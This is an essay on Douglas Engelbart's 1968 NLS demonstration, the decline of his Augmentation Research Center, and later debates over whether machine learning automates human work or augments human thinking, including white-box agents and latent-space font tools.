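The laboratory's unusual displays made the long-distance link easier. In Menlo Park, the computer drew each user's text on a five-inch tube, and a television camera filmed the tube and sent the picture to a monitor in the user's office. The group had chosen this arrangement as an expedient, at about $5,500 per workstation. Because every NLS display was already a television signal, the crew could send it to San Francisco by microwave and combine it with pictures of people. The conference needed so many cameras that most of the displays in Menlo Park were left without one. Later accounts give different speeds for the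 modems that carried Engelbart's commands back to the computer, but the difference matters little because keystrokes and mouse movements need far less capacity than a television picture.

English ran the production from behind the scenes, coordinating the people who operated the cameras, switches and mixers. Engelbart credited a team of 17 with the work as a whole.

Engelbart opened by asking the audience how much value an intellectual worker could get from having an office display and a computer that responded instantly, all day long. He spent the next quarter of an hour on basic editing, a shopping list and a map. He then described the program's goals, stepping through a series of statements whose hidden links called up each new view. After that, he presented the mouse, the keyset and the display hardware.

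Jeff Rulifson, the lead programmer, appeared from Menlo Park to show how the group had written NLS. The programmers kept their code in NLS files and used the outline to move around in it. They described the steps of each command in a special language, and a translating program turned the description into working software. They could often change a command's behavior by editing its description. Rulifson also showed the notes the programmers left for one another about bugs. NLS marked each note with the writer's identity and the time.

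Engelbart then showed other files from the group's daily work, including a user's guide, the text of the conference paper and a file of messages. NLS had no mail function, so the group had agreed to write the recipient's initials, a pound sign and the sender's initials in any statement meant as a message. A content filter could then find, for example, every message addressed to English. Engelbart called the computer's functions the "service system" and the habits and methods people built around them the "user system." The messages depended on both, as he had expected from his 1962 framework.

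A little over an hour into the session, Engelbart called Bill Paxton, a colleague in Menlo Park, over an intercom. He asked for Paxton's terminal number, typed it in, and made his own text appear on Paxton's screen. Paxton could point at the text with a second cursor, but only Engelbart could give commands. "My bug is more powerful than yours," Engelbart told him, using the group's word for the cursor. Then Paxton's face appeared in a corner of the display, and the audience could watch him while the two men discussed the shared document.

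Engelbart handed over control, and Paxton demonstrated a keyword search of the documentation for NLS. Engelbart, English and Evans credit him with this part of the system. Paxton chose several keywords about files and gave one a weight of two. NLS listed the matching entries, with those that matched the most heavily weighted keywords first, and each entry led to a description of the relevant procedure. The sound failed during the search. Paxton blamed the telephone company's operator, and Engelbart joked that he had seen Paxton hang up.

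Engelbart closed the demonstration by describing the planned ARPA network, which would link some 20 computers across the country. He expected it to respond quickly enough for him to run NLS from Cambridge, Massachusetts. His laboratory would provide an information service for the network's users.

According to Scientific American's *The computer mouse at 40*, the audience gave the team a standing ovation, which English later said surprised all of them. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The Demo* puts attendance at about 1,000, while *Doug's Great Demo* puts it at about 2,000 and describes the hall as packed. The hall had 2,000 chairs, so the higher figure may be its capacity. Charles Irby recalled in *Doug Engelbart Introduction* that he was "completely blown away." He found English afterward, offered to help, and joined the laboratory.

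### What the demonstration could prove

The demonstration showed that a time-sharing computer could respond fast enough for people to edit, search and navigate structured text on a screen, and that two people in different cities could work on the same document. It also showed that the people who built NLS could use it fluently, even when things went wrong. When the content filter stalled, Engelbart carried on with the keyboard until the filter recovered. According to notes that an attendee, brampitoyo, took at a later panel, Rulifson recalled that the computer crashed during the presentation and that the team had written a program to restore it. These faults made it harder to dismiss the session as a trick, and Engelbart invited anyone interested to an open house to see more.

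The files he displayed were also evidence that the group relied on NLS for real work, though its experience with the system was short. Engelbart said the time-shared version had been running for about six months and that about six consoles were working, with six more to come. The conference paper describes twelve consoles and a system just becoming operational.

Some of what the audience saw went beyond what the system could do in everyday use. Engelbart had rehearsed and prepared many of the views in advance. He acknowledged that the equipment for computer-aided collaboration between terminals was still a few months away, and that the session with Paxton would need "a little bit of people aid too." The session showed the audience how such collaboration would look, but people did some of the work by hand.

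The demonstration gave good evidence of speed, but it did not show whether NLS helped people understand more or solve harder problems. The trade magazine Electronic Design (1969) explained that Engelbart's group used screens because speed was critical to better performance, which would let people attack more difficult problems. But Engelbart did not solve a hard problem on stage or compare the group's work with anyone else's. He told the audience that the group's study of itself had been a struggle but was "beginning to pay off," and gave no measure of the benefit.

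The laboratory could have run the kind of controlled test that Engelbart had dropped from his plan in 1962. It could have trained some outside engineers to use NLS, given others equal practice with a well-indexed paper version of the same documents, and asked both groups to find the faults in an unfamiliar design. The laboratory's experiment with pointing devices shows that it had the skills to run such a test.

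## Engelbart's collective program and the fate of his laboratory

Engelbart expected from the start that groups would gain more from augmentation than individuals would. In the fictional demonstration in his 1962 report, the researcher Joe describes several people at linked workstations who build one shared structure of notes and arguments. Two people who want to change the same material each take a copy and merge the results later. Anyone who disagrees with a colleague's point attaches an objection to it, with a tag showing that the team must eventually resolve the disagreement. Joe says that three people working this way seem more than three times as effective as one augmented person and "perhaps ten times as effective" as three similar people without computers.

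These figures were guesses, since no such team existed. They also do not establish how much of the gain would come from working together. If three unaided people get three times as much done as one, the augmented trio would do thirty times the work of one unaided person, and an augmented person working alone could do almost ten times the work of an unaided one. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from making each person more capable.

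At first, NLS did little to test the guess. According to *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002), Engelbart's student David Evans complained in a 1969 dissertation that it was a "highly developed monologue support system." That year the group began building the Journal, a permanent archive to which any user could submit a message or document. The Journal gave each item a catalog number, notified its intended readers, and prevented anyone from altering it, so later writers could safely link to it. It collected more than 30,000 entries in five years. Bardini and Friedewald judge that it worked well for circulating half-formed ideas quickly, but are less certain that it ever helped with planning, as its designers had intended.

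### Collective IQ and the shared repository

By the 1990s, Engelbart described his goal as raising collective IQ, by which he meant how well a group or society develops, shares and applies knowledge to hard problems. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, Engelbart (1992) named the process he thought this depended on CoDIAK, for the concurrent development, integration and application of knowledge. He pointed out that people had always done this, whether they kept their knowledge in their heads, on clay tablets or in computers, and he wanted to make them much better at it.

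In this scheme, every group continually updates a repository of knowledge that has three parts. "Intelligence" is what the group gathers from outside, such as articles and news of suppliers. "Dialog records" are its memos, minutes, comments and reasons for decisions. "Knowledge products" are its current plans, specifications and budgets, which Engelbart had called the group's "handbook" in 1972. Suppose a supplier warns an aircraft manufacturer that a bracket tends to crack. The engineers file the warning, argue about alternatives in the dialog records, and change the specification, linking it to the warning and the discussion. Someone who proposes the old bracket three years later can find out why the engineers dropped it.

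The process is "concurrent" because many groups do it at once, and one group's product is another's intelligence. Engelbart's example was a major aircraft program with 2,000 to 3,000 people and as many as 6,000 supplier companies in three tiers. If each company kept its knowledge in a form that the others could not open, this would seriously harm the program. He therefore called for an "open hyperdocument system," a set of common standards that would let a link from someone in another company lead straight to the right passage, whatever software each person used.

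Such a repository is useful only if people maintain it. Someone has to file the warning, link it and revise the specification, often for a colleague they will never meet. Engelbart expected people to develop the necessary skills and habits as the tools improved. The Journal's mixed record suggests that recording a group's discussions is easier than integrating them into a plan.

### Doing the work, improving it, and improving how to improve

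Engelbart divided what an organization does into three activities. A is its ordinary business, B improves A, and C improves B. For the aircraft manufacturer, A includes designing, building and selling aircraft. Suppose engineers need ten days to approve a change to a part, because they have to search several departments' files for everything the change affects. A team working on B could link the files, train the engineers to use them, and cut the time to six days.

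If the B team takes two years to spread each such improvement from a trial group to the whole company, a C team could find out why. It might discover that nobody times tasks before a trial begins, so other departments don't believe the results. Once the company does this routinely, the next improvement might spread in a year.

Engelbart explained the difference in terms of calculus. Money spent on A raises the organization's capability once. Money spent on B raises the rate at which capability grows (the first derivative), and money spent on C raises the rate at which that rate grows (the second derivative). Suppose the manufacturer's capability is 100 points and rises by 5 points a year. Spending on A could add 10 points immediately, spending on B could lift the yearly gain to 7 points, and spending on C could increase the yearly gain by a point each year, so that it runs 5, 6, 7 and so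 on.

| Money spent on | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 135 | 160 |
| B | 114 | 135 | 170 |
| C | 111 | 135 | 195 |

The figures are invented, and they assume that C work keeps producing benefits, which Engelbart believed but had not shown. *Boosting Collective IQ* (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1994), the outline of a seminar he gave with his daughter Christina, set "ever-accelerating" improvement as the objective. On the invented figures, C is the worst choice until the fifth year, which makes it hard to justify to a manager or sponsor who wants results sooner.

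Engelbart proposed that organizations share the cost. He thought even competitors could cooperate on C, because methods of running trials or handling knowledge reveal little about a company's products. The members would use the shared tools for their own joint work first, which was bootstrapping on a larger scale. In 1994 he told Eklund that six to ten organizations and about half a million dollars a year would make a great start, but that he was still trying to get the consortium going while companies were cutting costs. He said earlier trials with business customers had taught him a lot, but nobody had organized them on the bootstrapping plan. He later worked with a consortium of disaster response organizations, which he cited in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* as an example of groups that have to learn and use new information quickly.

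### How the laboratory came apart

Engelbart developed most of this scheme after he lost his laboratory, the Augmentation Research Center. In 1967 he had volunteered the laboratory to run the information center for the planned ARPA network. He came to see the network's users as the next community that could adopt NLS, after his own programmers. His staff disliked his decision to volunteer. ARPA gave the center only vague instructions, and the other research groups on the network mostly thought of it as a library.

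Several veterans of the laboratory, including English and Rulifson, left in 1970 and 1971 for the new Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). Bardini and Friedewald date the end of ARPA's funding to 1974. Engelbart told Eklund that the final blow came in the fall of 1976, when SRI replaced him as director about six weeks after his house burned down. Within weeks more of his staff were leaving for PARC, which eventually employed about fourteen of them. SRI put the system up for sale, and in 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold computer time to businesses, bought it. Tymshare renamed the system Augment and hired Engelbart, but would not let him talk to customers in case they began asking for changes.

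Engelbart acknowledged that many computer researchers thought NLS was too complicated. Former colleagues told him that people at PARC felt an "explicit antipathy" toward it. PARC's designers wanted machines that newcomers could use easily. They kept the mouse, paired it with an ordinary keyboard and dropped the keyset. The same preference for simple tools hurt the laboratory on the ARPA network, where users had less powerful mail programs and saw no need for the one in NLS.

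PARC also had a different idea of what a computer was for: its Alto of 1973 was a machine for one person, whereas NLS users shared a computer and its files. Engelbart complained of the Alto that, even on a network, "it wasn't shared stuff." In a passage from his history *What the Dormouse Said*, reproduced in Lloyd's *Forty years after the Mother of All Demos* (2008), the journalist John Markoff writes that the 1968 audience was dazzled partly because the whole machine seemed to serve one person. If so, people could admire the demonstration and still go on to build personal computers.

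Laboratory members who worked on the network blamed a conflict between research and service. Richard Watson wrote in a 1973 memo that the information center had to build on NLS, often understood its users' needs in NLS terms, and so sometimes failed to meet them. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the center, replied that colleagues still treated its staff as "a nuisance." The network's users needed a finished, stable service, but the researchers kept changing the system, as their job required.

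Other accounts emphasize strife within the group. In January 1972, Engelbart divided the staff into four "pods" that had to meet for at least two hours a week to discuss themselves and the organization. People complained that he developed ideas alone and then surprised them. An outside consultant reported that the relationship between the leader and everyone else dominated the laboratory more than it did most workplaces. Some staff turned to Erhard Seminars Training (est), a self-improvement course whose leaders could be harsh and humiliating. Engelbart offered to pay half the fee and for a time sat on est's board. Bardini and Friedewald argue that the episode set staff members against one another and began the laboratory's collapse.

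Much of their evidence about est comes from a fictionalized account that Jacques Vallée published in 1982. Bernstein (2024), reviewing Bardini's book *Bootstrapping*, calls this reliance "discomforting," though the laboratory's electronic records support the wider story. Vallée also told Bardini in an interview that he stood by his version.

In his subtitle, Markoff credits the counterculture with shaping the personal computer industry. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive interview with seminal 1960s computer visionary Doug Engelbart*, which discusses the book, says in its headline that the counterculture "smashed" the work of leading researchers. But some of the key people at PARC took est too, and PARC flourished. Alan Kay, one of its leading researchers, told Bardini that the area's loose atmosphere had helped.

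The order of events also counts against est as the main cause. English and Rulifson had left before the pods existed. Twelve days before Engelbart launched the pods, Watson wrote that the laboratory and its information center were "somewhat of a joke" to people at a network meeting. The trouble with colleagues elsewhere therefore came before the strife, which probably made that trouble harder to repair. The departures of 1976 came after Engelbart had lost support and his position, so they were partly a result of the collapse. Engelbart believed that his sponsors had only ever appreciated parts of his work, which would explain why they gave up on a program whose largest benefits were always some years away.

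### Tricycles and bicycles

Engelbart thought a tool could be good even if it was hard to learn. He told Eklund that if ease of use were the test, everyone would still be riding tricycles. A bicycle is unnatural and difficult at first, but its rider can go much farther. He made the same point about computers in 1992, when he doubted that people could reach high performance with "controls designed to be easy to use by a past generation." He proposed letting users choose among several interface styles that shared one vocabulary of commands, so they could move to more demanding controls as their skill grew.

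He also remembered a talented programmer who refused to work with outlines, saying that he didn't think that way. After some time in the laboratory, the man noticed how easily he could tuck away and rearrange material, and he changed his mind.

Engelbart's reply is more convincing for people who use the tool often. Suppose a system takes 40 extra hours to learn and then saves ten minutes a day. Someone who uses it every working day recovers the time in 240 working days, or about a year, and benefits for the rest of their career. Someone who saves ten minutes only once a week needs more than four and a half years. The laboratory's staff used the system daily, but many users of the network's information center used it only occasionally, so ease of learning was a sensible standard for them.

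The comparison with a bicycle also assumes that the harder tool is better once a person has mastered it. Roberts's comparison of text editors gave NLS some support on basic editing, but nobody had shown that its more difficult features were worth the effort of learning them. Engelbart (1995) writes in *Toward Augmenting the Human Intellect and Boosting our Collective IQ* that the commercial version ran at its peak on more than 20 large computers across the country and "truly transformed" work in many organizations. Its use there shows that people outside the laboratory could learn the system, but the only evidence of how much they gained is Engelbart's own description.

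### What others adopted

Personal computers made the mouse and windows familiar, and the World Wide Web made links familiar. McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft company that had taken over Augment in the 1980s, shut down Engelbart's program in 1989. He then founded an institute, which worked from offices lent by Logitech, a company that had sold more than 300 million mice by the time The Almanac (2001) profiled him.

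Even these inventions spread in a reduced form. Engelbart thought the Web had shown only a small part of what linked documents could do. In his system, readers could link to any passage, however short, and choose how much of a document to see. His 1992 design also let a document's readers find every later passage that cited it. The Web's ordinary links ran in one direction, and an author usually had to mark a passage before anyone could link to it.

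Engelbart considered it essential to deliberately develop working methods and training alongside the tools, but hardly anyone took up this part of his program. Companies bought computers and taught people to operate them, but few kept a permanent group to redesign the work and the software together. But the journalist John Naughton, whom Lloyd quotes, thought Wikipedia came closer to augmentation than any piece of software. Its volunteers worked out rules for sources, disputes and revisions while they used and changed the site, much as Engelbart had wanted organizations to do.

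Engelbart thought people's habits, skills and organizations were harder to change than their machines, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. In a biography published by the institute, his daughter writes that he feared that if nobody made the effort, technology would advance far ahead of the methods for using it, and people would use computers to automate human activities instead of augmenting them.

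## The view that machine learning belongs to a rival project

Some writers believe machine learning is the kind of automation Engelbart feared, and that it inherited the aim of automating human work from AI, the field it grew out of. AI researchers have usually counted it a success when a machine does alone what once took a person, whereas Engelbart wanted people to understand and solve more. These aims can conflict, because someone who has a machine solve a problem (cognitive outsourcing) may understand it no better than before. As the machine improves, an employer also has less reason to pay for better working methods, notation or training, which made up most of what Engelbart meant by augmentation.

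### Two camps

The historical version of this view begins with two laboratories near Stanford University in the early 1960s. Markoff (2024), in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, places them on opposite sides of the campus and calls their visions "diametrically opposed". McCarthy, who had moved there from MIT, founded the Stanford AI Laboratory to build a machine with all the physical and mental abilities of a person, and hoped to do so within a decade. Engelbart's laboratory was meant to extend the abilities people already had. Stockman, in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, similarly contrasts Engelbart with Marvin Minsky, whose AI laboratory at MIT tried to give human thought to a machine.

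The Pentagon paid for all three laboratories, so they could have competed for its money. The computer scientist Jonathan Grudin has argued that AI and human-computer interaction did compete for resources, and that the second field flourished during "AI winters," when enthusiasm for AI collapsed. Engelbart's history offers only limited support for this argument, though it may be true of the two fields over several decades. His ARPA funding grew through the 1960s, while the agency was also funding AI. He told Lowood and Adams in 1987 that ARPA had "carried" AI for many years, and he counted this among the agency's contributions, though he thought the field still had to prove itself. He did lose his lead programmer, Rulifson, to SRI's AI group, where Rulifson worked before joining PARC. But English and many of the others who left went to PARC, drawn by personal computing.

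The camps also shared ideas and funders. McCarthy had campaigned for time-sharing, without which NLS could not have served several people at once. Licklider's office funded both Minsky and Engelbart. He placed his own proposal between the two camps, in a section of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) headed "Between 'Mechanically Extended Man' and 'Artificial Intelligence'." He hoped that a person and a computer, tightly coupled, would "think as no human brain has ever thought."

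### What the two sides said of each other

In a popular story, Minsky tells Engelbart that his group is going to make machines intelligent, and Engelbart asks what Minsky is going to do for the people. The story is usually told without a first-hand source, so it is best treated as hearsay.

Engelbart did leave a first-hand account of a similar encounter. Before he wrote his 1962 report, he approached Allen Newell, who was developing early problem-solving programs at the RAND Corporation with Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. Engelbart told Lowood and Adams that Newell's group could not see why anyone would build something special for people if machines were going to be smart enough. He was paraphrasing others' views some 25 years later, so his account is good evidence of how the conversation struck him but weak evidence of Newell's exact position. Engelbart gave up looking for allies soon after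 the conversation.

By Engelbart's account, AI was one of several neighboring fields whose researchers disappointed him by not understanding his idea. In the memoir that Irby introduced, he recalled a specialist in information retrieval who grew angry because Engelbart would not agree that his whole idea was information retrieval.

Engelbart was much warmer about the branch of AI that led to today's neural networks. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the thresholds at which its units fired. Charlie Rosen, a friend who worked within fifty yards of Engelbart at SRI, raised money to build one. Engelbart remembered this as SRI's first AI activity. He called the perceptron "a very reasonable model" of the brain's neurons and said he had felt a lot of empathy for Rosenblatt over the years.

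Current machine learning belongs to AI as a field, and many of its developers share the ambition that Markoff attributes to McCarthy. But its methods do not come from the people whom Engelbart found dismissive. McCarthy and Newell mostly worked by writing out rules and symbols for a machine to follow, and machine learning derives more from the perceptron than from their programs.

### What Engelbart wanted from AI

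Engelbart expected to borrow from AI. In the outline he sent to Bush, he listed about ten fields that had contributed to his subject, including linguistics, educational psychology and management science. He also praised AI research there, including "heuristic programming," the writing of programs that solve problems by rules of thumb. Years later, according to a talk preserved by the Bootstrap Institute, he showed a diagram of his program with AI, psychology, linguistics and computer science all contributing to the basic research on augmentation.

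Heuristic programs appealed to Engelbart because writing one required a researcher to work out how a person breaks a problem into smaller steps, and he needed the same knowledge to redesign a capability hierarchy. A learned model can solve a problem without anyone working out those steps. Engelbart's early enthusiasm for AI therefore shows that he did not object to the field, but it is weaker evidence that he would have welcomed systems whose methods nobody wrote down.

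Engelbart's remark that people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries is even weaker evidence. He was describing the steady growth of language, tools and methods, which he saw as an artificial extension of the abilities that evolution had produced. He was applying the rival field's name to his own project, and the remark doesn't show whether he approved of that field's work.

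Engelbart also did not think automation was unique to AI. Barnes sums up his goal as "augmentation not automation," but when Engelbart complained in 1995 that the industry was still "automating what you used to do," he was talking about ordinary commercial software. In *Vannevar Bush Symposium 1995 Closing Panel* (1995), he blamed the marketplace for rewarding products that were easy to learn. His complaint would apply to a word processor that only speeds up typing, but it might not apply to a machine learning model that let people work in a way they never had before.

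### White-box agents

The current form of the view concerns what researchers choose to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that the dominant program in Silicon Valley treats AI as almost entirely a way to automate human labor. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think too much research goes into automating everything, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the intellectual culture of computer science.

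They trace the bias to how developers train and judge AI systems. Most systems are "black boxes," which developers evaluate by their final output. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, may learn to produce a new painting in the same style, but it cannot take a painter through the steps of making one.

Unger and Narayanan propose "white-box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate products, so people can step in partway through. To build them, developers would need "process traces", their term for records of how people do a job from beginning to end. Programmers have published huge numbers of these, because a public code repository stores each change to a program as well as the finished version. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable. Engelbart also began with programmers,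 but because their work was easy to test and would speed up his own research.

Unger and Narayanan support the proposal with a thought experiment. Programmers write source code in words and symbols that other programmers can read. A compiler then translates it into a binary, a long string of numbers that the machine can run but people can hardly read. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had to train coding agents to produce binaries directly. A programmer who asked such an agent for a payroll system would get one that ran. But if it miscalculated overtime, the programmer could not correct the overtime rule and keep the rest, and could only ask for another binary. Unger and Narayanan think software engineers would find these agents dystopian, because the agents would replace them instead of amplifying their abilities. They believe most other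 professions are now in that position, and they want to give those professions the equivalent of source code.

The thought experiment shows well what people lose when they see only results, but other professions may not be able to have an equivalent of source code. A programmer who edits source code changes what the program does, whereas a list of assumptions may have no such connection to the conclusion next to it. Suppose an agent tells a lawyer that a claim is worth $140,000, and lists as its assumptions a 40 percent chance of winning $500,000 and $60,000 in costs. If the lawyer lowers the chance to 30 percent, an agent that actually used those figures will lower the value to $90,000. But if the agent reached $140,000 in some other way and added the figures afterward as an explanation, the lawyer has learned nothing about the advice and cannot steer it. A white-box agent has to actually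 use the assumptions it shows, and records of how lawyers work will not guarantee that it does.

Readable steps also help only if someone reads them. Coding agents produce source code, but a programmer who accepts a thousand lines without reading them is not much better off than one who accepts a compiled binary. The one advantage is that a colleague can still inspect the code later.

An agent's speed matters too. Unger and Narayanan compare a slow agent to someone who leaves the room for 20 minutes every time you ask a question. You can delegate to such a person, at best, but you can't have a conversation with them. Users of batch computers had the same problem in 1960, and Engelbart's group spent much of its effort getting rid of the wait.

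The data that white-box agents need could just as easily be used to replace workers. A record of a lawyer's working day, for example, could teach an agent to show its reasoning to lawyers or to do their work without them. Unger and Narayanan report that companies are already rushing to collect process traces, and that Meta is studying its own employees "the better to replace them."

### Why a tool for automation makes a poor partner

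In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the MIT economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika argue that developers can't aim for full automation and let people work with whatever falls short, because automation and collaboration call for different designs. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, which do a job without their users' expertise, from collaboration tools, such as chain saws and stethoscopes, which are useful only to someone with expertise. One product can contain both, but in any single task it serves as one or the other. When a tool designed to automate a task falls short, its user has to accept or reject its answer with no good way to decide, as happened to radiologists with one diagnostic system.

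Their main example comes from aviation. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The pilots, who had little recent practice flying by hand, suddenly had to take over while the cockpit systems issued at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They stalled the aircraft, which was still fit to fly, and it crashed.

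A heads-up display, by contrast, is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into a single symbol, the flight-path vector. Without it, the pilot has to assemble that picture from several instruments. The pilot still flies the aircraft, so if the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls. Engelbart would have recognized the display as an example of symbol structuring, since it gives the pilot a better representation to think with.

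Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tires when pilots landed with these displays than when they used automatic landing systems. They give no figures, and the comparison would make the displays look safer than they are if pilots tend to leave the more difficult landings to the automatic system. The argument about the handover does not depend on this comparison, only on the system sometimes failing and a person having to take over quickly.

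Autor and Manyika's argument depends on human expertise remaining necessary. They acknowledge that nobody wants to collaborate with a fully automated machine such as an elevator. They compared full automation to jumping a canyon, where getting halfway across is no use, and predicted in August 2025 that AI would not be ready to make the jump for most of the next decade. If AI can do whole jobs reliably sooner than that, their argument will cover fewer jobs.

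In a 2022 essay on what he calls the "Turing Trap," the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines that imitate people become substitutes for them, so workers lose bargaining power to whoever owns the machines. If AI augments people instead, they remain necessary and can demand a share of the gains. He also expects augmentation to create more value in the long run, because it lets people do things nobody could do before, whereas imitation only makes existing work cheaper. He thinks technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate.

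Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. Markoff concedes that increasing the power of the human mind also points to a world that needs fewer people. Engelbart's fictional Joe guessed that three augmented people working together might be as effective as thirty without computers. An employer with thirty workers and a fixed amount of work could then dismiss twenty-seven of them. The remaining three would be augmented in every sense Engelbart intended, so protecting employment and raising people's ability to understand are separate goals.

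In *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) treats AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artifact appears to do human cognitive labor. Her examples include technologies much older than computers, such as the abacus and the alarm clock, which took over from the "knocker-upper" whom workers paid to wake them. Guest considers the relationship harmful when it displaces human cognitive labor, beneficial when it enhances it, and neutral when it replaces it.

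Guest's classification gives a name to cases that the contrast between automation and augmentation handles badly. An automatic transmission does not make drivers wiser, but it leaves few people worse off, so it looks like neutral replacement. Because Guest classifies relationships, the same device can fall into different categories. A calculator might enhance the work of an engineer who uses it to compare more designs, but displace the thinking of a pupil who has yet to learn arithmetic. If she is right, the ancestry of machine learning does not determine whether it opposes Engelbart's aim. Stockman thinks Minsky and Engelbart had entirely different philosophies, but she finds that Microsoft's Copilot, a product of machine learning, matches much of what Engelbart and Licklider proposed. Her evidence is largely Microsoft's marketing, so it does not show what users gain.

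### Whether designers have a choice

All of these proposals assume that somebody can steer AI toward augmentation, and the history of AI research gives one reason to doubt it. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson," the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods using ever more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human expertise. If he is right, a company that builds a tool around what doctors know may lose to a competitor that just trains a bigger model.

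The publisher Tim O'Reilly accepts the lesson but not the conclusion. O'Reilly (2026), in *Human-Pilled*, argues that a language model contains vast knowledge but needs a person to give it focus. A manager at his company wanted to hire another engineer for an overloaded team, and an AI agent that reviewed the team's work recommended the same. When the company's chief technology officer told the agent to consult O'Reilly's library of expert books, it advised that another hire would make things worse and that the team should first find out how much time it spent on repetitive manual work. O'Reilly believes the model already contained much of this material but had not applied it until someone directed it to the books.

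O'Reilly, who sells expert knowledge, offers a single anecdote and does not show that the second answer was better. Developers could also train a model to consult the right experts without being told. O'Reilly notes that people's role in starting a model's work is shrinking a little as agents take on longer tasks.

A better reply is that Sutton's lesson is about how to build capable systems and leaves open what they should be capable of. Developers could use the same general methods to train a model to give correct answers or to leave its users able to answer the next question themselves. But the first takes far less human time. A computer can check a million answers overnight, while a million ten-minute sessions with people would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Because general methods need a great deal of feedback, they are easier to apply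 to goals that a machine can check without people, and most of those goals are tasks for the machine to do alone.

Business incentives also favor automation over augmentation. An employer who automates a job saves the whole wage and can measure the saving. If the employer instead makes a worker more capable, keeping that worker may require higher pay, and the benefit may be hard to measure, a problem Engelbart also had with his sponsors.

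Unger and Narayanan reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that favors automation, and they point out that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after automation disappointed them. Autor and Manyika describe an earlier failure, the "factory of the future" that General Motors opened in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. The company closed the plant in 1992. But such failures give businesses a reason to choose collaboration only where automation doesn't yet work. Where automation works, Unger and Narayanan's plan, which relies on the market, needs customers who will pay extra to understand what the machine has done.

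## The view that learned models can supply new tools for thought

People mostly use learned models to get answers, which is one reason critics see machine learning as automation. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen proposed another use in their 2017 essay, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They argued that a model picks up regularities in its examples that nobody has written down, and that a good interface could turn these regularities into operations for people to think with. They took their aim from Engelbart's 1962 report, and their essay is the fullest argument that machine learning can continue his project.

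### Outsourcing and transformation

Asking a computer for the best move in a game of Go is cognitive outsourcing. Cognitive transformation changes the representations and operations that people think with. Carter and Nielsen's historical example is Descartes, who explained in 1637 how to express geometry in algebra. A geometer who learned the method could treat a circle as an equation and find where a line crosses it by solving for a number. Their modern example is Photoshop. Before it existed, nobody could have thought of applying the "clone stamp," which copies one part of a picture over another, to a particular layer of an image, as an experienced user now can.

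Carter and Nielsen accept that outsourcing is important but consider transformation the deeper aim. Their reason resembles Engelbart's Neo-Whorfian hypothesis. People think with words, maps, graphs and algebra that others invented, and they absorb these so thoroughly that they stop noticing them. A new representation can help with every later problem it applies to, while an answer helps with only one. Carter and Nielsen would value such changes even if machines came to outperform people at every mental task, much as people still enjoy learning chess.

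The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* connects Carter and Nielsen's distinction to one between competitive and complementary artifacts. A complementary artifact is one that people can internalize, so they think better even without it. A practiced abacus user, for example, can calculate by picturing the beads. This standard is stricter than Carter and Nielsen's, since the clone stamp is of little use to someone without an image editor.

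Outsourcing can also change how people think. Nielsen told Sina (2025), in *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology*, that a mathematician in 1980 who ran into a five-page algebraic expression gave up. The program Mathematica made such expressions manageable by doing the algebra, so its users can consider problems they would once have abandoned.

### The font tool

Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for a type designer who has sketched a font and wants to try bold, italic or narrow versions. A 64-by-64-pixel image of one letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. Most combinations of those numbers look like television static, and very few look like letters.

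James Wexler trained a neural network that produces a letter from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. Each choice of 40 numbers is a point in the model's latent space, and the network converts it into 4,096 pixel values. After training on more than 50,000 fonts, the network could closely reproduce any of them from a suitable point. Forty numbers are too few to describe a letter pixel by pixel, so the network has to rely on what letters have in common. It can also draw fonts that were not in the training set.

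The tool computes a direction for boldness, called a "bolding vector," from examples, because none of the 40 variables is labeled "boldness." It averages the latent vectors of some bold fonts, then subtracts the average of the latent vectors of some non-bold fonts. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015) introduced this technique.

Suppose a model had only two latent variables. Two bold fonts lie at (6, 3) and (8, 5), so their average is (7, 4). Two non-bold fonts lie at (2, 1) and (4, 5), with an average of (3, 3). The bolding vector is then

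(7, 4) − (3, 3) = (4, 1).

To make a font at (1, 5) somewhat bolder, the tool adds half of this vector and arrives at (3, 5.5). Adding the whole vector gives (5, 6), which is bolder still, and subtracting it gives a lighter font. The network then draws the letter for the new point. Users can define their own operations in the same way. If a user picks five to ten fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) and five to ten without, the tool creates a control for adding or removing serifs.

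In the real model every latent vector has the same length, so the tool must adjust its addition to preserve it. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, explains why length matters. If each of 100 coordinates comes from a standard bell curve, almost every point lies about 10 units from the center, since √100 = 10. Two random points usually lie at nearly right angles, so their midpoint is only about 7 units out (10/√2). Random sampling produces hardly any points there, and the model tends to produce poor output from them. White therefore moves from one point to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.

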